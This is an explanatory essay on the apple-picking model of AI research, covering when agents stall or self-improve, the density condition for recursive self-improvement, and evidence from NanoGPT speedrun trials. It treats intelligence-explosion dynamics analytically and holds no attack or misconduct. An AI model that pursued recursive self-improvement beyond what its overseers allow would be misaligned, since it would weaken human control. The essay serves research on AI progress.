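# Bottom-heavy and top-heavy research opportunities, and what they imply for an intelligence explosion

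## What does it mean for research opportunities to be bottom-heavy or top-heavy?

A field of research is bottom-heavy, for AI systems of a given ability, when most of its undiscovered improvements are easy enough for those systems to find, and top-heavy when most are too hard. The terms are used in a debate about how far AI can speed up its own development. AI systems already improve some of the code that trains AI systems, but it is an open question whether they will run out of improvements within their reach before they become able to find harder ones.

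In this debate, an improvement is a change to an algorithm that gives the same result with less computing power ("compute"), or a better result with the same compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new way of training a language model needs half the compute to match the old way, its gain is two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by 2026, better algorithms had made it 700 times faster to train a language model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

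Research agents now find some improvements too. A research agent is a language model inside software that lets it edit code, run it, read the score and try again. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a trial in which the company ran two such agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for two weeks in spring 2026. They worked on one track of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. The agents could change the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights at each training step), schedules, starting values and some other settings. After about 10,000 training runs, their best entry needed 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

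### From Good to the returns on reinvestment

A better training algorithm gives a better model for the same money, and the better model can then drive a better research agent. I. J. Good described this loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

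In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what quantity would justify the word "unquestionably". He looked at how much ability an AI system gets back when it uses its ability to improve itself, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with the multiplication factor *k* of a nuclear pile, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if *k* is above one. The first human-made critical pile, at *k* = 1.0006, doubled its output every two minutes.

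Yudkowsky then sketched a case for each side. In the "intelligence fizzle", the easy improvements run out quickly and each further gain takes exponentially more effort, so reinvesting the gains soon stops being worthwhile. In the explosion, an AI system rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware, and by the time the easy improvements run out it can do things it couldn't do before, such as designing molecular factories that build faster processors. The two cases differ in how capable the system is when the easy improvements run out.

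More recent models keep the idea of a threshold and add that a system may cross it in both directions. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this ratio is above one, small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. But the ratio can fall back below one as the remaining opportunities get harder, which ends the amplification.

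Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same thing under the name "growth spurts". They also distinguish two ideas that people often confuse. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up while human labour and compute stay fixed. They define an intelligence explosion strictly, as AI ability going to infinity in finite time. For most purposes, it is more useful to define it loosely, as very fast growth in AI ability that comes from AI improving AI. The term "recursive self-improvement" is vaguer still. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use it whenever models help to build models, while others reserve it for growth that needs no people.

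Observers disagree about whether researchers' use of AI marks the early stages of Good's loop or something more mundane, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing over a growing share of its AI development to AI systems, but that a system able to design its own successor is neither here yet nor inevitable. Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that the self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff.

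### Height, reach and density

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turned the low-hanging fruit into a model. The two METR researchers, who published it on April 7, 2026, take the metaphor literally. Undiscovered improvements are apples on a tree. The height of an apple is how hard it is to find, on a scale from 0 to 1. People can find apples at any height on that scale. An AI agent is a robot that costs less to run but can only find apples up to some height λ, its reach. (How to put real units on the scale is a problem of its own; for now it only ranks improvements from easy to hard.)

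Suppose that two fields hold ten improvements each, at these heights:

| Height | Bottom-heavy field | Top-heavy field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 4 |

An agent with a reach of 0.5 can find eight of the ten improvements in the bottom-heavy field and three of the ten in the top-heavy field, so the reachable share, F(λ), is 0.8 for the first field and 0.3 for the second.

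If the next generation of agents reaches 0.75, one more improvement comes within reach in the bottom-heavy field, and three more in the top-heavy field. The density, f(λ), measures this difference. It is the number of improvements close to height λ or, if they are counted as shares of the whole, the slope of F at λ. The field with the larger share within reach can have the lower density, as in the table, because a field with few improvements within reach of present agents may have many just above it. The share limits what agents can do before they stall. The density determines how much a slightly better agent would add, so it matters more to whether progress can be self-reinforcing.

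Improvements can affect one another, which the apple-picking picture ignores. One improvement can reduce the gain from others. When Gundlach and colleagues combined changes they had first tested one at a time, they measured a total gain of 7.9x, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7x. An improvement can also make new ones possible. Cunningham and Shetty note that a human discovery often opens up room for discoveries by agents, but they leave this out of their model to keep it simple.

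Cunningham and Shetty drew differently shaped trees for different parts of AI development. They drew pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, as top-heavy because it takes a lot of time and money to tell whether a change will work at full scale, so agents can't rely on trial and error. They expected agents to do well at elicitation, which means getting better work out of a finished model by changing its prompts or the software around it, because ideas there are cheap to test. They call these diagrams "very heuristic", which is fair, since the shapes are guesses based on how each kind of work goes and nobody had counted the opportunities.

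One later experiment fits the guess about elicitation. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had one research agent rewrite another's software while the underlying language model stayed the same. Over eight days the first agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which raised the best score so far on hidden test data. On four outside benchmarks, the final version matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. So agents can find useful improvements to agent software. It is harder to say whether the field is bottom-heavy, because that depends on what share of the possible improvements agents can reach, and we don't know how many this agent missed.

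### Height depends on the searcher

Whether a field is top-heavy depends on the agent doing the research. Cunningham and Shetty use "low apple" to mean whatever an agent finds easy, which may differ from what a person finds easy. METR (2026) reviewed the 77 records set in the speedrun's small-model track by March 2026, four of which include an AI agent in their credits. One of those agents, Dualverse AI's Station, discovered that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting called window_size, a bug that human contributors had missed for months. The bug is simple, and a ranking of difficulty based on how clever ideas look to people would have placed it among the easier finds.

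The same opportunity can also be at different heights for different agents. METR (2026) later started several models from the speedrun's 78th record and gave them large budgets. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR tested the final code again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found gains that held up. The newer models could therefore reach some improvement on the same code, though not much, while the older models could reach almost none.

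The software around a model also matters. Srikanth and colleagues tried their agents on a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the eight-day run. Two of the rewritten agents found the same family of changes in every trial, while the agent they descended from and the one built by engineers found something comparable in one trial at most. A claim like "pre-training is top-heavy" therefore makes sense only if it specifies an agent and a date.

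The shape also changes as the search goes on. In Cunningham and Shetty's main drawing, a person and a robot have each picked four apples, but their trees are left in very different states because the robot could take apples only from the bottom. Similarly, once an agent finds all eight easy improvements in the table's bottom-heavy field, the remaining two are beyond its reach, and the field is as top-heavy for that agent as it can be. For this reason, METR expects lower returns when an agent starts from code that another agent has already worked on.

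### The number of improvements

Whether a field is bottom-heavy or top-heavy depends on the proportion of its improvements that are within reach. A field with 1,000 improvements, 300 of them within reach, is as top-heavy as the second field in the table. Cunningham and Shetty explain in a footnote why proportion matters for how the work in a field will divide between agents and people. People tend to go where their effort earns the most, which evens out the returns to human effort across fields, whether their trees are thick or thin. The remaining difference between fields is the ratio of low apples to high ones.

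For other questions, the amount of improvement left matters a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that runs at 50 percent efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Agents might be able to find every remaining improvement, which would make the field completely bottom-heavy, but those improvements together would only double the kernel's speed.

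### Difficulty and size

An improvement can be hard to find and small, or easy to find and large. In the speedrun, contributors got a 30 percent speedup by importing FlexAttention, a ready-made tool for the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to one another. They got 8 percent from U-Net skip connections, which adapt a pattern from 2015 computer vision to language models. Of the two, Cunningham and Shetty count only the skip connections as a deep contribution. Likewise, changes that METR rated shallow or moderate account for roughly 21-fold of the contest's 31-fold speedup. Those ratings reflect how obvious each idea looked to the METR researcher who sorted the records with help from Claude Code, so they are only a rough measure of how hard the ideas would be for an AI agent to find.

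Evidence that a few ideas produce most of the gains does not by itself show that AI research is top-heavy, or that agents that tinker could never have found those ideas, because the size of a gain doesn't measure how difficult the idea was to find. Gundlach and colleagues trace 88 percent of the efficiency gains that they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The other was a new ratio between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Earlier researchers had got that ratio wrong partly because they worked with small models, so the right ratio was arguably hard to find more because the experiments were expensive than because the idea was deep.

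The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because F counts every improvement equally, whatever its size. Suppose that in the bottom-heavy field of the table, each of the eight low improvements raises efficiency by 2 percent and each of the two high ones raises it by 50 percent. An agent that finds all eight low improvements has found four fifths of the total but raised efficiency by only 17 percent. The two it cannot find would raise efficiency by a further 125 percent.

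## How far can AI agents of fixed ability push a field?

An agent of fixed ability will find the improvements within its reach and then stall. How much it finds before people become more cost-effective depends on what share of the improvements it can reach and how much its search costs. Cunningham and Shetty work this out in a static model that holds the agents' reach fixed, so it doesn't cover agents that improve their successors.

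### The two groups of improvements

In the model, a single searcher finds the same fraction of the remaining improvements with each unit of spending. If the first million dollars finds half of the improvements, the second million finds half of the remainder. After a searcher with search rate s spends x, a share exp(−s·x) of the improvements it can find remains undiscovered.

Human spending reduces the whole field at the rate s_H. Agents and people both work on the reachable share, F, so their rates add up in the exponent for that group. Only human spending reduces the other group, which lies beyond the agents' reach. Adding the two groups gives

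improvements remaining = F·exp(−s_H·x_H − s_A·x_A) + (1 − F)·exp(−s_H·x_H)

where x_H is the spending on people and x_A the spending on agents.

With a budget of x, agents working alone find F·(1 − exp(−s_A·x)) of the field, which levels off at F. People working alone find 1 − exp(−s_H·x), which keeps rising towards the whole field. Agents initially find improvements at a rate of F·s_A per unit of money and people at a rate of s_H, so agents lead at first if F·s_A is larger than s_H. People overtake them later because agents can't find more than F of the field. The agents' expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up.

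*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with human experts on AI research tasks. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly this pattern in the results, with agents doing better than the experts on small budgets and worse on large ones.

The budget at which people catch up with agents depends on the shape of the field. In the table of ten improvements, the bottom-heavy field has a reachable share of 0.8 and the top-heavy field has one of 0.3. Purely for illustration, we set s_H to 1 and s_A to 5, so that agents search five times as fast as people for the same money. At these rates, people find 63 percent of a field with one unit of spending. In the bottom-heavy field, people catch up with agents at a budget of 1.61 units, when each group working alone would have found 80 percent of the field. In the top-heavy field, they catch up at 0.23 units, when each would have found only 20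 percent.

Making the agents cheaper has a limited effect on when people catch up. If the agents searched ten times as fast again for the same money, people would still catch up at 1.61 units in the bottom-heavy field. In the top-heavy field, the catch-up point would move from 0.23 to 0.36 units. No further saving could push it beyond that, because people need only 0.36 units to find 30 percent on their own. METR expected a similar limit in its speedrun trials. Its agents spent 70 to 90 percent of most budgets on experiments, many of them probably wasteful, but METR thought cutting the waste was unlikely to raise the largest speedup they could reach.

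### Why a second run adds so little

METR asks why an agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 can't be run twice for twice the gain. In the model, the second run gains less because it searches the same group of improvements, and the first run has already found nearly all of them.

One agent can be as good as one human, but Cunningham and Shetty write that "two agents are not as good as two humans". In the bottom-heavy field, an agent run with a budget of 0.55 units finds 75 percent of the improvements. A second run with the same budget finds another 4.7 percent. A person given the second budget instead would find another 10.6 percent, because the person can also find the hard improvements that the first run left untouched.

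Earlier human work, by contrast, removes easy and hard improvements in equal proportion, so it leaves agents with less to find but doesn't make them any worse compared with people. After one unit of human spending in the bottom-heavy field, 37 percent of the improvements remain, and four fifths of those are still easy. Agents that start there find fewer improvements than they would have from scratch, but they bring the total found to 93 percent instead of 80.

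### When to switch from agents to people

Someone with a fixed budget should spend each unit of money where it finds the most. The next unit spent on agents finds improvements at the rate

F·s_A·exp(−s_H·x_H − s_A·x_A)

and the next unit spent on people finds them at s_H times everything that remains:

s_H·[F·exp(−s_H·x_H − s_A·x_A) + (1 − F)·exp(−s_H·x_H)]

Both expressions contain the factor exp(−s_H·x_H), which cancels when we set them equal. Solving for x_A then gives the amount to spend on agents before switching to people:

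x_A = (1/s_A)·ln[F·(s_A − s_H) / ((1 − F)·s_H)]

Human spending has dropped out, so the switch comes after the same amount of agent spending regardless of how much human work came before. More simply, agents are the better buy as long as the share of remaining improvements within their reach is above s_H/s_A, a threshold of one fifth in the example. That share starts at four fifths in the bottom-heavy field and three tenths in the top-heavy field. If it starts below the threshold, it is never worth running agents. If agents can reach every improvement, it is never worth hiring people, because the share never falls to the threshold.

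After the switch, all further money goes to people. Their work depletes both groups of opportunities equally, so agents never become the better use of money again. It is therefore best to fund agents first and then people, without alternating.

| Illustration with s_A = 5 and s_H = 1 | Bottom-heavy field (F = 0.8) | Top-heavy field (F = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Most that agents can find | 80% | 30% |
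| Spending on agents before the switch | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Share found by then | 75% | 12.5% |
| Human spending needed to find the same share | 1.39 | 0.13 |
| Saving from using agents | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Budget at which people alone catch up with agents alone | 1.61 | 0.23 |

The switch comes well before the catch-up point. Between the two, the agents are still ahead in total, but each further dollar would achieve more if spent on a person. METR regards the saving as a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon, though harder to estimate. The saving and the expenditure horizon are close when agents find nearly everything they can almost at once and then stop.

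Agents save very little in the top-heavy field. With a total budget of one unit, people alone would find 63 percent of the improvements in either field. Using agents first raises this to 84 percent in the bottom-heavy field but only to 64 percent in the top-heavy one, even though the agents search just as fast in both.

The model also makes it hard to say how much of the progress is due to AI. In the bottom-heavy field, with the same budget of one unit, the agents alone would find 75 percent with their part of the money, and the people alone would find 36 percent with theirs. Together they find 84 percent rather than the sum of 111, because both would have found some of the same easy improvements.

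### A jump with each new generation

A more capable agent can make some improvements that earlier agents could not. Spending on agents then yields more progress than spending on human researchers again, until the agents have made most of those improvements. Cunningham and Shetty therefore predict that progress will come in jumps, one for each generation of models, with human work in between.

The jump is permanent, but afterwards people find the same fraction of the remaining improvements per unit of spending as they did before it. On a logarithmic chart of the improvements remaining, each generation of agents shifts the line for human work down without making it steeper. In the bottom-heavy field, for example, the first generation puts people 0.83 units of spending ahead of where they would have been, and that lead stays constant. Models in which AI multiplies the output of human researchers,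 or replaces them, predict a lasting acceleration.

The size of each jump depends on the field. Suppose that a second generation reaches a height of 0.75, searches no faster than the first, and starts where the first left off. In the bottom-heavy field, the first generation found 75 percent of the improvements, and the second adds 12.5 percent before switching becomes worthwhile. In the top-heavy field, the first generation found only 12.5 percent, and the second adds 37.5 percent. A disappointing first generation of agents is therefore weak evidence about how much the next will add.

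Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to be hard to see in overall progress. Developers release models in quick succession and keep updating the software around them, so the jumps overlap. Human discoveries keep creating new opportunities for agents. People also use language models in their own research, which speeds up progress between jumps.

Comparing different models on the same problem should show the jumps more clearly. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun, all starting from a recipe that needed 3,290 training steps. The human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best run. Opus 4.8 had reached 3,180 steps after 24 hours, and the newer Opus 5 had reached 3,045. GPT-5.5 had reached 3,234 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,160.

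Newer models got further in the same time, but that could mean that they can reach harder improvements or that they search faster. Prime Intellect found that almost all the models had the same winning ideas and differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one noisy trial, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. If that is typical, how far an agent gets depends on its ability to recognise a small gain as well as on the ideas it can think of. A day is also too short to show a ceiling. The best run, by Fable 5, was down to 3,010 steps after 24 hours and reached 2,726 over the following week or so.

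Overall progress looks more like a sustained acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic that found AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the change, and the assessors saw no strong diminishing returns.

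That finding counts against the expectation that agents would stop making progress, but it doesn't refute the static model, which describes agents of fixed ability. A lab that keeps replacing its agents could see steady acceleration even if each model on its own stopped finding improvements within weeks. Most of the evidence that might settle the question is confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.

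### Do people take the easy improvements first?

The model assumes that people find easy and hard improvements at the same rate, so earlier human work doesn't change the mix of those that remain. This assumption is convenient but not obvious, since most researchers would try the easy ideas before the hard ones.

Suppose instead that people find improvements within an agent's reach at a rate of 3 and the others at a rate of 1. The bottom-heavy field starts with 80 percent of its improvements within reach. After one unit of human spending, only 35 percent of the remaining improvements are within reach, and an agent that searches at a rate of 5 finds barely more per unit of spending than a person does. The field has become top-heavy for the agent, even though the agent hasn't changed. If people work this way, agents will look much better in young fields than in mature ones, and a trial on a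 new problem will overstate what they can do for an old one.

The speedrun records give some support to both views. METR reviewed them and found deep ideas throughout, so people evidently don't find ideas in strict order from shallow to deep. Muon, an optimizer that developers have since used in far larger models, was the third record, and Paired Head Attention, a new attention mechanism, was the 58th.

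But of the first 20 records, only Muon was an invention, and the others imported or adapted existing techniques. Inventions made up a third of the later records. METR estimates, very roughly, that an invented change takes about eight times as much effort per 1 percent of speedup as a copied one. If agents also find copying easiest, people have already made many of the improvements that agents could have made. All four records credited to AI agents by April 2026 were imports or adaptations, although METR points out that a random handful of recent human records would look much the same.

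On balance, the assumption probably makes mature fields look too favourable to agents, by an unknown amount. One could test it by starting the same agent from an early human record and from a late one, and comparing its progress from each with what people spent to make the same gain. METR started some runs from the 12th record but found signs of contamination in the models' training data. Any old starting point can have this problem, because a model may have learned the later solutions during training.

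### Discoveries that lead to others

The static model also starts with a fixed stock of improvements, but in the spring speedrun trial, the agents depended heavily on new human work. In one stage, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. When the agents could draw on other contributors' latest proposals, they set records again. Claude's best entry used Contra-Muon, a method Claude found only because a restart made it fetch the newest proposals.

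If a hard discovery by a person exposes several easy improvements, the share of improvements within the agents' reach rises again, and running them again becomes worthwhile. People and agents would then take turns for as long as people kept making discoveries, and the agents would add something each time. Their contribution would look much more like the lasting boost in the older models than like a single jump. How much the two kinds of model differ in practice therefore depends on how many easy improvements each hard discovery exposes, which nobody has measured.

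Agents can also create opportunities for themselves. In the later trial, where they had no internet access, the stronger models retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Prime Intellect reports that Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tuned under an older recipe. Kimi K3 removed two changes that had contributed to its previous record after a third change made them useless. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but helpful together.

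An agent's ceiling is therefore less fixed than in the model, because working on a field changes what the agent can find there. But there is still a ceiling, since none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled ones already in the literature.

### Aiming the search

In the model, the chance of finding one improvement doesn't depend on which others have already been found, but real researchers decide where to look. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this and say it isn't clear whether accounting for it would change the implications much.

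It could change at least one of them. Suppose people spread their effort evenly over the ten improvements of the bottom-heavy field, and agents then find the eight easy ones. If people know which ideas are exhausted, they can put all their effort into the other two and might find them up to five times as fast. The human line would then get steeper after the jump, whereas the static model keeps it parallel. If people can't tell, they'll keep wasting effort on the exhausted ideas, and the original prediction holds.

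Agents may be able to aim their search too. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models discovery as a prioritised search, in which predictions about what will work determine what to test first. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) argues that AI would be no help if the quality of each possible design were an independent random draw, because only testing a design would reveal whether it was good. But AI could help a great deal where similar designs perform similarly. In terms of the static model, an agent that learns from its failures will search faster than its first few attempts suggest, and may reach improvements that blind trial and error would never find.

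The model treats progress as purely a matter of thinking, but tests also cost money. Cunningham and Shetty say the model's main omission is the scarcity of compute for experiments, though they call its importance arguable. This scarcity may limit agents more than people. Two leading speedrun contributors told METR that they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. A single METR agent run could cost up to $10,000, most of it for experiments.

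### People who work with AI

The model's largest omission is people who use AI in their own work, which is how most researchers now use it. Cunningham and Shetty reply that AI will both speed people up and replace them, and that their model covers only replacement. They expect replacement to matter more in the long run but say it isn't clear which matters more now.

METR adds that a person with an agent should do at least as well as either alone, provided the person knows when to use the agent. It also cites evidence that people sometimes do worse with AI help than without it.

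METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment on this kind of joint work. Participants had eight hours of active time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the experiment compares two AI models, it doesn't measure how much either adds to unaided work, but it does show that a better AI model can make people faster. The static model rules this out by holding s_H fixed.

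A higher s_H would also change when agents are worth running on their own. If AI help doubled the human search rate in the example from 1 to 2 at no extra cost, the switch in the bottom-heavy field would come at 0.36 units, when two thirds of the improvements had been found, instead of at 0.55. In the top-heavy field, agents would no longer be worth running alone at all.

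## When do the gains from easy improvements put harder ones within reach?

By finding every improvement within their reach, agents may help researchers build better agents, which can find harder improvements. Cunningham and Shetty add this feedback to the apple-picking model by letting the robot eat the apples it picks and grow taller. Whether the process keeps going depends on how many new apples each bit of extra height brings within reach.

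They call this version "just a proof of concept", and their main conclusion from it is that AI systems will improve themselves recursively if the low-hanging apples are dense enough. "Low-hanging" is a little misleading, because the apples that matter in their equations are the ones just above the agents' present reach, which may be low or high.

### From one generation to the next

The dynamic model moves in steps, one for each generation of AI models. In each step, agents find every improvement up to their reach, λ. People have found a fraction h of the improvements that lie above the agents' reach but below a height of 1, the limit of what people can find. Counting all the improvements up to height 1 as one whole, the share found so far is

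a = F(λ) + h·(1 − F(λ))

and the reach of the next generation is

next λ = b·max(0, a − ā)

The minimum, ā, is the share of improvements researchers must find before they can build a useful agent. Beyond that point, finding another tenth of all improvements adds a tenth of b to the next generation's reach.

Before there are any agents, people work alone and their returns diminish. If they find a tenth of the remaining improvements in each step, they will have found 19 percent after two steps and 27 percent after three. With ā at 0.2 and b at 1.2, the first useful agent arrives in the fourth step and has a reach of only 0.085.

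Agents can eventually pass a height of 1 and find improvements too hard for any person. F(λ) then exceeds 1. A value of 1.2 would mean that agents had found a fifth more improvements than people could ever find.

In the simplest field, improvements are spread evenly, so F(λ) = λ. If b is 1.2, ā is zero and humans do no work, agents with a reach of 0.5 find half of the improvements up to height 1. The next generation has a reach of 0.6, and the one after that has a reach of 0.72. Each generation reaches 20 percent higher than the last, whatever the starting reach.

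The dynamic model assumes that each generation finds everything it can. Cunningham and Shetty think this is reasonable because labs will keep paying for agents until the returns are low. But in the static model's top-heavy example, people became more cost-effective than agents before the agents had found half of what they could reach. A lab that switched to people at that point would build a shorter next generation than the dynamic model predicts, unless those people found the rest of what the agents could reach. A lab that cared about its next model would have a reason to run the agents for longer.

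### The density condition

Imagine that one generation's reach is greater by a small amount, d. Its agents find about f(λ)·d more improvements, and these raise the next generation's reach by b·f(λ)·d. If b·f(λ) is above 1, the extra reach has grown in passing from one generation to the next. Cunningham and Shetty therefore say that progress with agents alone is self-sustaining if and only if

b·f(λ) > 1

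They hold human work fixed when they state this condition, but fixed doesn't have to mean zero. If people have already found a fraction h of the improvements just above the agents' reach, only the other 1 − h are new when agents get there. The condition that follows from their own equations is

b·(1 − h)·f(λ) > 1

The published version is exact when h is zero or when agents have passed height 1, above which people find nothing. Otherwise it overstates the feedback. In the evenly spread field, b·f(λ) is 1.2 at every height, so below height 1 the corrected condition fails once people have found more than a sixth of the improvements above the agents' reach.

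Human progress weakens the feedback between generations of agents, but it still gets them to any given height sooner. This is because it also adds directly to *a*, which makes the next generation taller. If people have found a quarter of the improvements above the agents' reach in the evenly spread field, agents that start at 0.5 pass height 1 in three generations. Without the human work, they need four.

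### Two fields worked through

The agents' reach rises only if b·(a − ā) is larger than the present λ, whether or not the density condition holds. If reach is rising, we can use the density condition to predict whether each rise will be larger than the one before. Often only one of the two conditions is met.

This example keeps b at 1.2 and both ā and human work at zero. It compares two fields that both have further improvements above height 1. In the bottom-heavy field, F(λ) = √λ, so half of the improvements that people could find lie below a height of 0.25. In the top-heavy field, F(λ) = λ², so half of them lie above 0.71. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real field.

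| Generation | Bottom-heavy, from 0.1 | Top-heavy, from 0.8 | Top-heavy, from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.38 | no gain | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.74 | no gain | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.03 | no gain | 1.54 |
| 4 | 1.22 | no gain | 2.85 |

In the bottom-heavy field, reach rises by 0.28 in the first generation and by 0.36 in the second. The increases then shrink to 0.29, 0.19 and 0.11, and reach levels off at 1.44. At that level, agents find just enough improvements to build another generation with the same reach.

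In the top-heavy field, progress continues only if the agents start with a reach above 0.83. Agents that start at 0.8 find 64 percent of the improvements, which is enough to build agents with a reach of 0.77. The lab already has better agents than that, so progress stops. Agents that start at 0.9 find 81 percent, and each generation gains more than the last.

The density condition holds in the top-heavy field at every height above 0.42, including a long stretch where agents make no progress. At a height of 0.6, b·f(λ) is 1.44, but agents find only 36 percent of the improvements, which gives a reach of 0.43. A value above 1 means that differences between agents grow from one generation to the next, so agents below the threshold fall further short of it.

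The bottom-heavy field has the opposite combination: agents slow down but still pass human reach. At a reach of 0.74, b·f(λ) has fallen to 0.70, yet the next generation still gets to 1.03. Agents can therefore improve a lot after they stop accelerating. Burtsev gets a similar result from a different model. In one of his scenarios, the feedback is never strong enough for gains to amplify, but it still brings broadly competent AI forward from 24 years away to 21, and a much more capable level from 96 years away to 74. These scenarios are also illustrations.

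So a bottom-heavy field favours an early burst of progress that may fade, while a top-heavy field favours a stall, followed by acceleration if something lifts the agents past the threshold. Easy improvements get the process started, but for it to keep accelerating, agents need to find more and more improvements as they become more capable. The usual intuition that easy improvements make an intelligence explosion more likely and hard ones make it less likely is therefore not quite right.

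Where the two fields end up depends on what improvements exist above height 1. If there are none, *a* can never exceed 1, no agent can have a reach above 1.2, and the bottom-heavy path and the top-heavy path from 0.9 finish at the same height. The acceleration in the last column after the second generation comes entirely from improvements that no person could find, so no record of human research can show whether they exist.

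In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that people sometimes assume recursive self-improvement would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. He lists several lower ceilings, including the best possible neural network, the available training data, and limitations of the AI system that starts the process. The bottom-heavy path also stops at a lower ceiling, 1.44, even though there are always more improvements above it.

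### Getting past a threshold

Agents that stall at a reach of 0.8 in the top-heavy field need only a small increase to start improving again. If a larger training run raised their reach to 0.84, they would pass height 1 five generations later with no further increase in compute. The first of those generations would gain less than 0.01, so the run might look disappointing at first.

People can help by finding hard improvements themselves. In the top-heavy field, the threshold disappears once people have found about 22 percent of the improvements above the agents' reach. Even agents that start with no reach will then eventually get past height 1 without further human work.

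The gains from easy improvements can take a long time to put harder ones within reach. If people have found 25 percent of the improvements and then stop, successive generations reach heights of 0.30, 0.38, 0.43 and 0.47, and the rises keep shrinking until the eighth generation, which gains only 0.02. The rises then start to grow, and the eighteenth generation passes height 1. Someone who saw only the first eight generations might reasonably predict a ceiling a little above 0.57. Burtsev finds the same difficulty in his model, where a process that has only just become self-amplifying can look like ordinary progress.

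A third way past the threshold is a discovery that creates new easy improvements. Agents at 0.8 would start improving again if a new method added easy improvements equal to 3 percent of those that people could find. Burtsev also allows for such breakthroughs and expects that they could produce several episodes of amplification, each ending when its opportunities run out.

The minimum needed for a useful agent, ā, also affects these thresholds and ceilings, although it doesn't appear in the density condition. Raising ā from zero to 0.2 raises the threshold in the top-heavy field from 0.83 to 1.03, so agents would have to surpass people before they could make progress alone. In the bottom-heavy field, the same change lowers the ceiling from 1.44 to 0.90, so agents never catch up with people.

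### Gaps

Both of these fields have improvements at every level of difficulty. A real field might have a cluster of easy improvements, then a gap, then a cluster of hard ones that all depend on some new idea. Agents whose reach falls inside the gap gain nothing from becoming slightly more capable.

Whether a gap in the improvements stops progress depends on its width. Suppose half the improvements are spread evenly between heights 0 and 0.4 and the other half between 0.7 and 1. Agents that find the whole lower half build a generation with a reach of 0.6. That is inside the gap, so progress stops, even though the density condition holds comfortably on both sides. If the upper half began at 0.55, the same generation could reach some of it, and progress would continue.

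People could get agents across the wider gap by finding a little more than a sixth of the improvements above it. Any of these would do, because in the model every improvement makes the next generation taller by the same amount. In practice it probably matters which ones they find. A theory that explains why a method works may make many hard problems easier, while another adjustment to a learning rate will not.

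The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, makes a similar point by comparing AI tools to machines that can jump two metres in the air, and so get over the lowest walls in a mountain range. People climb in stages, leaving markers and looking for partial results. Tao thinks the tools have been very poor at this and either solve a problem or fail. An intermediate result turns one hard step into two easier ones, which in the apple-picking model amounts to putting apples in the gap. Agents that produce only complete solutions would depend on people for these intermediate results.

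A distribution can also be thick in the middle and thin at both ends. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, a forum post, describes AI self-improvement this way. In its account, AI systems are at first too weak to help much, later they return more ability than researchers put in, and at the end further improvements become very hard to find. The post then divides the work into categories, such as fixing bugs and cleaning data, and gives each a separate curve without numbers. A burst in one kind of work can stop because another kind holds it back, as in the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

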